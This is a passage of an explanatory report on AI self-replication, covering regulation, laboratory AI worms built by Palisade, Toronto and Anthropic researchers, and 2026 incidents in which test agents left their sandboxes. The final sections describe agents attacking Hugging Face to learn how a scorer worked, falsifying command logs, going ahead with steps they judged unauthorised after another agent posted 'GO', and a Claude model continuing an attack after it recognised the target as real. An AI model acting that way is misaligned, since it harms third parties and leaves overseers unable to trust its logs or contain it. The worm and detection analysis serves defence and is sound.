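Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law that summer, also lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among those that deserve attention. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not by itself impose obligations. Article 55 does oblige developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public or the economy, but it does not set a limit for replication.

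The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet that duty. Developers who sign it must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication separately, among the abilities developers should consider when they identify risks.

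The Code also requires signatories to protect model weights from dishonest employees and from self-exfiltration, in which a model tries to copy out its own weights. If a model's self-exfiltration amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, they must report it within five days. They must also define levels of risk for each of the four areas and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code comes closer than any other official text to making replication a reason to hold up a release, although developers set the limits themselves. It is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

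California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down any covered model they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without that requirement. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". To count as catastrophic, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

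Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to a thousand rented servers and injured nobody, the incident would not qualify on that basis. The developer might still have to report it under another provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. But that provision might not apply if the model had only used a login that someone had left in a file, because that need not involve deception.

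New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was better suited to such a case. Its definition of a safety incident included the "escape" of a model's weights if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect in January 2027.

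In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control.

Chinese documents address replication more directly. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that future systems might acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and try to take control from humans. The framework is guidance without penalties. Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured risk zones come closer to a usable rule, although its replication test did not measure whether an agent could keep running outside a managed cluster.

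In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on international limits on AI by the end of 2026. The call does not specify the limits, but its organisers give examples, one of which would prohibit systems that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. That example comes from the Beijing statement of March 2024 and is just as broad.

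| Text | Names replication | Names loss of control | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, 2024 | Yes | As evading oversight | None |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Yes | As unintended issues of control | Guides interpretation |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | As an ability to consider | Yes | Signatories use it to show compliance |
| California SB 53, 2025 | No | Yes | Binding |
| Chinese governance framework, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Guidance |
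| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | In its examples | In its examples | None |

Lawmakers have mostly kept the broader concept of loss of control, which includes a model that resists shutdown while staying on one server. A rule about copying would miss that case. Loss of control is harder to apply, because people can disagree about whether a developer still has control, whereas an investigator can establish that there is an unauthorised copy on someone else's computer. Lawmakers were able to mention replication by name in some texts partly because those texts attach so few consequences to it.

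These laws have also affected what companies write, though the effect isn't visible in their better-known voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, has risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks as the EU Code. Anthropic also keeps a separate legal compliance framework, which covers loss of control.

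### Do other dangerous abilities arrive first?

A replication threshold gives little warning if a model becomes dangerous in other ways long before reaching it. Events have partly supported this objection. OpenAI rated one model High for cybersecurity and suspected that another was Critical while replication was still a research category. The whole chain METR described requires skill at fraud, server management and evasion over months, and a model with all of those skills could already help a human criminal do a great deal of harm.

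But abilities that arrive earlier can also make replication easier. An agent that can break into computers does not need to pass an identity check or earn money to rent them. In laboratory experiments in 2026, agents broke into other machines and installed working copies of themselves. OpenAI's definition of ARA excludes this combination of hacking and self-replication.

The cybersecurity threshold should catch such an agent before release. OpenAI's safeguards at that level protect the weights from theft, make misuse harder, and guard against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. They do much less once copies are running elsewhere. Defenders then need hosting companies that will act quickly on a warning, and a way to tell an agent's traffic from a customer's. A developer has little reason to prepare for this if none of its thresholds concerns copies outside its control.

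The objection therefore holds against using replication as the first warning sign, as Anthropic originally did, but is much weaker against a later threshold for agents that can survive and multiply.

### Is replication harmful in itself?

One argument against the criterion is that a copy of a harmless program is usually harmless, and companies start and delete copies of AI agents every day. On this view, developers should test for harmful acts, such as fraud or attacks on power stations, and treat copying as one of many ways to do more of them. OpenAI adopted this view by requiring severe harm in its definition.

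Replication can itself cause harm. The Slammer worm had no destructive code, but the traffic from its copies did serious damage. A self-replicating agent that needs expensive chips would also steal them or buy them with the proceeds of fraud.

The better reply is that a developer cannot correct or withdraw copies outside its control, so replication makes many harms harder to end, including ones that nobody tested for.

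Biologists accepted this reasoning in the 1970s, when they called for using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory before anyone had shown that any engineered strain would cause disease.

That does not justify limiting copies that an administrator can find and delete, since such a limit would mostly obstruct useful work. A sensible threshold would apply to copies that can keep running after someone with authority has tried to remove them.

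### Are open-weight models already beyond recall?

One objection to the self-replication criterion is that if the danger lies in copies that nobody can recall, publishing a model's weights already creates it. People have made thousands or millions of copies of popular open-weight models, and the developers cannot delete them.

This is right about recall but leaves out growth. A downloaded model spreads only while people want it, but an agent that could pay for or steal its own computers could keep spreading even if nobody wanted it. An ordinary user can switch off a downloaded model at any time, whereas the agent's copies would be on machines whose owners had not chosen to run them or had been misled about who their customer was.

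The objection does undermine a threshold that only some developers follow. If one company locks up a model that can replicate and another publishes an equally capable one, the first company's restraint achieves little. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic has a similar worry about pausing alone.

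The important decision about an open-weight model comes before publication, so testers have to consider what other people could add afterwards, such as further training, a better harness or a criminal's bank account. The EU's AI Act applies its rules on systemic risk to open models too. It also allows the European Commission to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model could only take down its own download page.

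## AI worms built in laboratories, 2024-2026

Since 2024, researchers have built two kinds of worm around language models and tested them on closed networks. Some are pieces of text that one model repeats to another. Others are agents that break into a machine and can install a model there, so they don't depend on an AI company to keep running.

### Worms made of text

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton built Morris II in 2024 and named it after Robert Morris's worm. It targeted email assistants, which use a language model to sort messages and draft replies. Hindustan Times' *What does the world's first AI worm mean for you?* describes the worm as a self-replicating prompt that spreads in the emails infected assistants write and may also contain an instruction to hand over data. Some assistants search old emails before drafting a reply, so the worm can remain inactive in a mailbox until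 a search retrieves it.

The researchers ran Morris II only in a controlled setting. A piece of text that has to survive being copied seems unlikely to learn as it spreads, though Hindustan Times suggests that Morris II could. In von Neumann's terms, Morris II is only a tape, and the email assistants supply the machinery that reads and copies it.

An assistant's operator can stop the worm there by requiring a person to approve outgoing mail. Without this check, the worm may still die out. Suppose an infected assistant writes to 20 people before someone notices, and one recipient in 30 has an assistant that would repeat the text. Each infected assistant then infects about 0.67 others on average (the reproduction number, R), so the worm dies out. It spreads only if more than one recipient in 20 has such an assistant.

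ClawWorm, from March 2026, attacked agents instead of email assistants. Its targets ran on OpenClaw, free software for agents that people leave running on their own computers. Such an agent keeps its instructions in files it can edit. ClawWorm got an agent to write the worm into those files, so a restart did not remove it. The agent then passed the worm to other agents it talked to.

An agent of this type could also copy only its own files and keep using a provider's model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the text files that define an OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. The larger model that Palisade Research copied in its experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much.

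### Breaking in and installing a model

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested in May 2026 whether agents could break into a machine and set up a model there. Air and colleagues connected two computers on an isolated network. One held the agent and a set of model files, and the other ran a web application with one planted flaw and no defences. The agent had to break into the second computer, copy the weights and harness to it, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

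| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
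| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues left out the runs in which a model refused the task. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it raises the success rate of GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. For the two open-weight Qwen models, the rate without refusals is probably the better guide, because anyone who has the weights can train the models not to refuse.

Only the Qwen agents installed their own weights. The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on their companies' servers, so the researchers had those models install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore shows that it could break into an easy target and set up another company's model.

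The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came mostly from much better ordinary system administration. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working model in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and had a working model in 29. The break-in was too easy to show much difference between the two models' hacking ability.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada with a single instruction. The agent broke into a second server, in the United States, installed itself and passed on the instruction. That copy did the same to a third server, in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to a fourth, in India. Each server had a different security flaw. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each, before the researchers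 stopped the chain.

One completed chain proves that this is possible but doesn't provide a success rate. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, 19% of attempts worked on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. An agent with one try at each would complete all three about once in a thousand times. A real worm could keep trying, and at a 6% success rate a copy would need about 16 attempts to make another copy. That would take less than a day if targets were plentiful.

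Suitable targets would probably be scarce. Even the smaller model needed a server with an expensive graphics processor (GPU), and few machines reachable from the internet have one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding suitable servers that an agent could break into. They did not test this, since they gave the agents the address of each target.

### A worm that chooses its attack

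In a June 2026 paper, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto described a worm they had built that could also infect machines too weak to run a model. The worm installed a model on computers with a GPU. On ordinary computers and cameras, it installed only the agent's software, which sent prompts to an infected machine that had a model. Because the worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU, no AI company could cut off its access to the model.

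The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had planted security weaknesses common in real company networks. Each run lasted seven days with no human help. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

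The paper also reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network. But 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it seems to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

The worm took roughly five days to reach half of the network. According to Gizmodo's *A fundamentally new threat*, the researchers expect the spread to get faster as devices run models more efficiently and the models get better at finding flaws.

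Earlier studies had mostly judged models this small to be poor hackers. The models lose track of passwords they have found, retry failed attacks, and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough but lack knowledge, and that a good harness can supply it and keep notes. They withheld most of the harness's design so that criminals could not copy it. This was sensible, but it means outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the worm's success came from the model and how much from the researchers' engineering.

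The worm also read public advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended, which a worm with fixed code can't do.

### Why one patch does not stop it, and what would

Suppose 20 flaws are equally common on a network and each vulnerable machine has one of them. Patching one flaw everywhere stops a worm that can use only that flaw, but a worm that can use all 20 loses just 5% of its targets, so an R of 3 would fall to 2.85.

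Other copies can also attack a machine after the first copy fails. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, highlights the Toronto paper's point about repeated attacks and the lack of a single point of control that defenders could take offline.

The Toronto worm needs a flaw or password that works, so a machine with neither is safe from it. In an average run, it failed to copy itself to more than 12 of the 33 machines. The headline of a Live Science article, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, therefore goes too far. Patching helps in proportion to how many openings it closes, but owners need to patch faster if worms can read the same advisories they do.

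Several other measures work without anyone knowing which flaw the worm will try next:

- Segmentation divides a network so that, for example, a camera cannot contact the accounting server. This leaves each copy with fewer targets. In the Toronto design it could also separate a copy from the machine that answers its questions, and the copy would then be unable to plan anything.
- Credential hygiene means using different passwords on different machines and not leaving them in files or databases. Every Palisade target had a stored login that let the agent take over the whole machine, which real web applications rarely expose.
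- Detection can rely on side effects that are hard to avoid. A worm that carries a model has to move or download a very large file, keep a GPU busy and search for other machines.

The Toronto worm had no single point of control, but its copies were not equally important. If only a few machines have GPUs, cleaning them could disable the copies on all the weaker devices, at least until the worm captured another machine with a GPU. A company could therefore protect its GPU servers first.

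Detection is harder in companies that work with AI because they often download models and run them on new servers. The Palisade agents also moved the files in several ways. In some runs, an agent downloaded the weights from a public site without being instructed to, which looks much like legitimate use.

Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix vulnerabilities. Fixing them could be useful, but letting the worm spread without permission would repeat the problems that Welchia caused in 2003.

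### Fifteen TV boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports three experiments on whether a worm could run on devices such as cheap streaming boxes, which are far more common in households than server GPUs. Zhou and Freeman work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

First they connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split one model, Gemma4-26B, across them. The model has 26 billion parameters, or learned numbers. It produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of a word, so a 100-word reply would take nearly six minutes.

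Next they checked whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, including Macs and small developer boards.

In the third experiment, the researchers released an agent on a network of eight simulated Android devices. It ran on GLM-5.2, which is open-weight but has 744 billion parameters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left a debugging connection open on each device with no password, so the agent had to do almost no hacking. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers called these results an upper bound.

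GLM-5.2 was far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. The agent's software copied itself from device to device and set up a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each. But every copy still relied on GLM-5.2 for decisions, so switching off its server would have stopped them all. The experiment therefore did not produce a self-contained worm. The other open-weight models in the test could not complete the sequence without GLM-5.2.

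Some news reports merged the experiments. For instance, Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* describes a program that spread by itself through smart televisions. The TV boxes only ran a model, and nothing spread between them.

### The gap, and the forecast that it will close

At the time of the experiments, models small enough to fit on cheap devices made too many mistakes to manage the whole process. Saxton saw a harmless example at home when he put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, roughly 33 times as fast as the TV boxes. He gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for anything else, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. He tested only six prompts in one evening,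 but an agent setting up software on an unfamiliar device would have to get many such steps right in a row.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. Zhou and Freeman measured that rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many general tests. A model's general score may not predict how reliably it completes a long technical job, so the date is uncertain.

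The forecast may be too cautious in one respect. Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, had copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs five months earlier. The tasks are not directly comparable, because Qwen3.6-27B had a powerful GPU and a harness that divided the work between two agents. Still, the result suggests that models of this size are becoming able to copy themselves.

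The forecast covers ability, and the hardware problem mostly remains. A model with 30 billion parameters would still need a group of TV boxes to run, and would still be extremely slow. Fixing that would require smaller models or faster devices. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions as likely targets some newer security cameras and video-conferencing kits, which contain chips designed for small models.

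Copies can also improve without a new model. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents inherited notes from earlier attempts. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. These agents can pass on a record of what worked, whereas inherited changes in von Neumann's design came from random errors.

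### How fast these worms are

Here are the laboratory worms next to Slammer, the fastest of the worms with fixed code.

| Worm | Where | What each new machine receives | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Internet | 376 bytes of code | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first |
| Palisade's chain | Four rented servers | Model and harness | About 54 minutes per machine |
| Toronto worm | 33 isolated machines | Agent software, and a model if there is a GPU | About 20 machines in seven days |
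| Anthropic's estimate for Qwen3.5-9B | TV boxes | Model | 28 to 51 hours to set up |
| Anthropic's estimate for Gemma4-26B | Groups of 15 TV boxes | Model | 71 to 150 hours to set up |

The researchers calculated the last two rows by counting the tokens a model needs to set up a copy and dividing by the speed of the TV boxes. Nobody has run the whole process on such devices.

The Toronto worm doubled roughly every 38 hours, averaged over the week. Even the shortest estimated doubling time for the TV boxes is about 12,000 times Slammer's.

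A slow worm can still infect many devices, because each new copy can infect others. If a worm doubled every two days and never ran short of targets, it would grow from one copy to two million in 21 doublings, or six weeks. Tom's Hardware infers that infecting two million devices would take months or years, because at 28 hours each the infections would require around 6,300 years of agents' work. That work would be shared among a growing number of copies.

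The size is realistic, because Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a group of hijacked devices under one operator), infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B, but Anthropic estimates that together they would do the work of only about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Tom's Hardware is right that this is little computing power for so much effort. Someone who wanted to flood websites with traffic, as Mirai's operators did, would care more about the number of devices.

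### How quickly defenders would have to act

Suppose a copy sets up one new device at a time and needs s hours for each. A fraction p of its attempts succeed, and it survives for L hours on average before someone removes it. Then:

R = p × L / s

This assumes that vulnerable devices never run out, that finding and entering one takes no extra time, and that a new copy starts work at once. If every attempt succeeds, R stays below 1 only if the average copy survives for less than s hours. With Anthropic's estimate for Qwen3.5-9B, s is between 28 and 51 hours.

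The limit is longer if some attempts fail. This table also uses the success rates from the test with inherited notes, but these rates are only illustrative because they come from a different task.

| Set-up time | Limit if every attempt works | Limit at 84% success | Limit at 45% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 28 hours | 33 hours | 62 hours |
| 51 hours | 51 hours | 61 hours | 113 hours |

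The formula slightly overestimates R because it counts unfinished set-ups, which produce no new copies. If each set-up takes 28 hours and defenders find copies at random times, copies can survive for about 40 hours on average before R reaches 1. On a device that erases itself every night, the set-up would never finish.

A day or two is much longer than the 33 minutes for Code Red, and people could act in that time, but they would first have to notice the worm. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the average copy survived that long and every attempt worked, R would be between about 5 and 9. The ten-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds, and a worm this noisy might be found sooner. But a TV box at home has no security staff, and its owner may never check it for infection.

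Splitting a model across several devices makes a copy more fragile. If each of 15 devices has a 5% chance each day that someone unplugs or restarts it, all 15 stay on for three days only about 10% of the time, and setting up one new copy of Gemma4-26B takes at least that long. The worm would need spare devices and a way to replace the ones it lost.

Internet providers may be in the best position to help, because they can see several gigabytes of model files arriving at a streaming box. Manufacturers could also stop shipping devices with default passwords, a practice the United Kingdom already bans. TechRadar reports that a worm has to trade speed against stealth. Copying itself slowly to avoid attention increases s and gives defenders more time.

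### What the critics say

Security experts have mostly accepted the results but questioned how far they apply outside the laboratory. Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, objected that Palisade used very soft test environments. Air and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that their targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. They reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research shows AI models getting better at breaking in.

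That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it lends less support to the warning by Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, that we are "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. He had in mind a system that copies itself to thousands of computers, and his group's longest chain used four. None of the experiments included a defender trying to find the copies, so they provide little evidence of how hard the copies would be to shut down.

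Another critic, Watkins, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs too many resources. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would also look suspicious. This argument is persuasive for the largest models, but it applies less to a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU and could be downloaded by a worm from a public site. Another expert in the article, Casanova-Mazet, thought the direction of progress mattered more than the present limits.

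Watkins worried more about people who use AI to attack others than about AI systems that roam the internet on their own. The Toronto researchers probably would not disagree, because a person would have to build and release a worm like theirs.

Schneier, who had called benevolent worms a terrible idea, objected to Anthropic's conclusion that society should prepare for replicators that are "here to stay". He told Scripps News that a kill switch is always possible because these are machines that run on electricity. He also thought that Anthropic was shifting responsibility to device makers and internet providers. In his view, AI companies should be liable for their products.

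Schneier is right that anyone can unplug a TV box, but the owners of machines infected with older worms often left them running. He himself pointed out that owners cannot tell whether such a device is safe, and that some home routers cannot be patched and have to be thrown away. His argument about liability is stronger. Liability would give a company a reason to consider what others might do with a model before publishing it, although it would be hard to prove whose model a worm had used if the worm's author had altered the model.

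David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the worm study, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. Joshua Saxe, who led Meta's work on AI security, worried that his colleagues were not taking such risks seriously enough.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts on the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. When the experts assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available, their median estimate of that chance roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. The survey is better evidence that specialists consider the threat serious than of how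 likely an attack is.

### Worms that nobody ordered, and attacks outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, people built the worm or told an agent to spread, but in an Anthropic test from August 2026, agents wrote self-replicating malware without being told to. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that several agents shared one virtual machine, each with instructions to rewrite the same system in a different programming language. None knew about the others. When they noticed that something was undoing their work, they wrote the malware to attack each other, within four hours. They also disabled user accounts and tried to hide their code.

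Nobody had asked the agents for a worm, so this is evidence about their propensity to write one. Their instructions conflicted, though, and they had enough access to the machine to compete for control of it. They wrote ordinary malware, which did not copy the agents or their models. An AI system that can write a conventional worm does not need to replicate itself to cause an outbreak, and the worm would be smaller and much faster than a self-replicating AI system.

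No AI worm of the Toronto or Anthropic type appears to have been publicly documented outside a laboratory by mid-November 2026, though a quiet one could have gone unnoticed. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the nearest case, which Google reported that month. Google's investigators found an exposed server on which an attacker had connected several language models. The system studied newly released patches, worked out which flaw each one fixed, wrote an attack and launched it with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims.

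The system attacked other machines without copying itself to them, so it was not a worm, and taking its server offline would have stopped it. But it automated the step that Guan and colleagues had warned about, turning the announcement of a flaw into an attack before owners have installed the patch. To make it a worm, an attacker would still have to add copying, and criminals may see little reason to, since they can run such a system from one server, keep control of it, and steal the computing power. Help Net Security describes a botnet that used leaked logins to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the logins.

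## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, whereas researchers in the laboratory experiments with AI worms had told agents to spread. The disclosed incidents are better evidence about containment than a planned experiment, because the companies had meant to keep the agents inside the test environments and the targets were real.

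### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. It also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do.

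In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It never intended to release this model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave notes for one another, and some got past the barrier between the sandbox and the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, used this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

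Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to a group of its machines, and downloaded four private collections of source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to security tests, according to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

### Why the agents did it

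Many ExploitGym tasks have no solution of the kind the test requires. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The true number of impossible tasks may be higher. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% cannot be solved through the intended flaw. If that is right, models must already have received credit for some of these tasks by other means.

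Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected an automatic scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

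OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution.

The agents do not seem to have been trying to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of completing their task but might teach other agents something, and several crashed or ended their own runs this way.

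The agents also influenced each other. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

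METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had too many records to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out.

METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified part of their command records, apparently as small tests of how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because METR found the false entries in records that OpenAI had supplied. Operators who read an agent's log to decide whether to stop it need to know which account is right.

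### How the companies discovered and ended it

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then the attack was fading, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of its main coordinators. METR does not know why those runs ended.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed a breach of the company's systems to an autonomous system of AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it could not ask the agents' operator to shut them down because it did not know who the operator was.

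OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network, where agents were still breaking into internal systems. The next day its staff found login details that the agents had taken from Hugging Face, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

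OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
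- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took it offline and found that they had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The agents first got unauthorised internet access through the internal service on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to shut them down. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and during that time agents gained full control of a research cluster.

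### What remained after the runs ended

The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could stop the agents by ending its own test runs. It began doing so on 19 July and had blocked new ExploitGym runs by the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything that used the internal model's family and secured the weights. Six days later it found one more version still running. A developer can therefore take more than a week to find every running version of a model, even inside its own company.

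OpenAI started every agent that took part, and the number of agents grew because it launched more tests. Its report does not describe any agent starting another. However, the agents' notes remained on the message board when a run ended, and agents in later runs read them and continued the same projects.

Access to computers also outlasted individual agents. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and OpenAI started rebuilding the affected systems. The clean-up therefore required more than stopping the agents, though what they left behind could do much less without a running model to use it.

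OpenAI's report does not mention anyone finding a model's weights outside the company, but it does not explicitly rule this out. METR could not settle the question because its investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. An explicit answer would have been useful because the agents had obtained powerful access to research systems.

### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during six of those runs. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside company. In each test, Claude had to find a secret piece of text on another machine and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic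 and Irregular had left the internet connection open.

One test used a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of its data. In each of these runs, it eventually recognised that the target was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's network.

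An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later realised that the target was real and stopped.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion. Axios has corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to state that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". The correction is fair in that Claude did not have to break through a barrier to reach the internet, but the result for the organisations it attacked was the same as if it had.

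Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often Claude would attack a real system given the opportunity, because a run with no working internet connection could not have produced such an incident.

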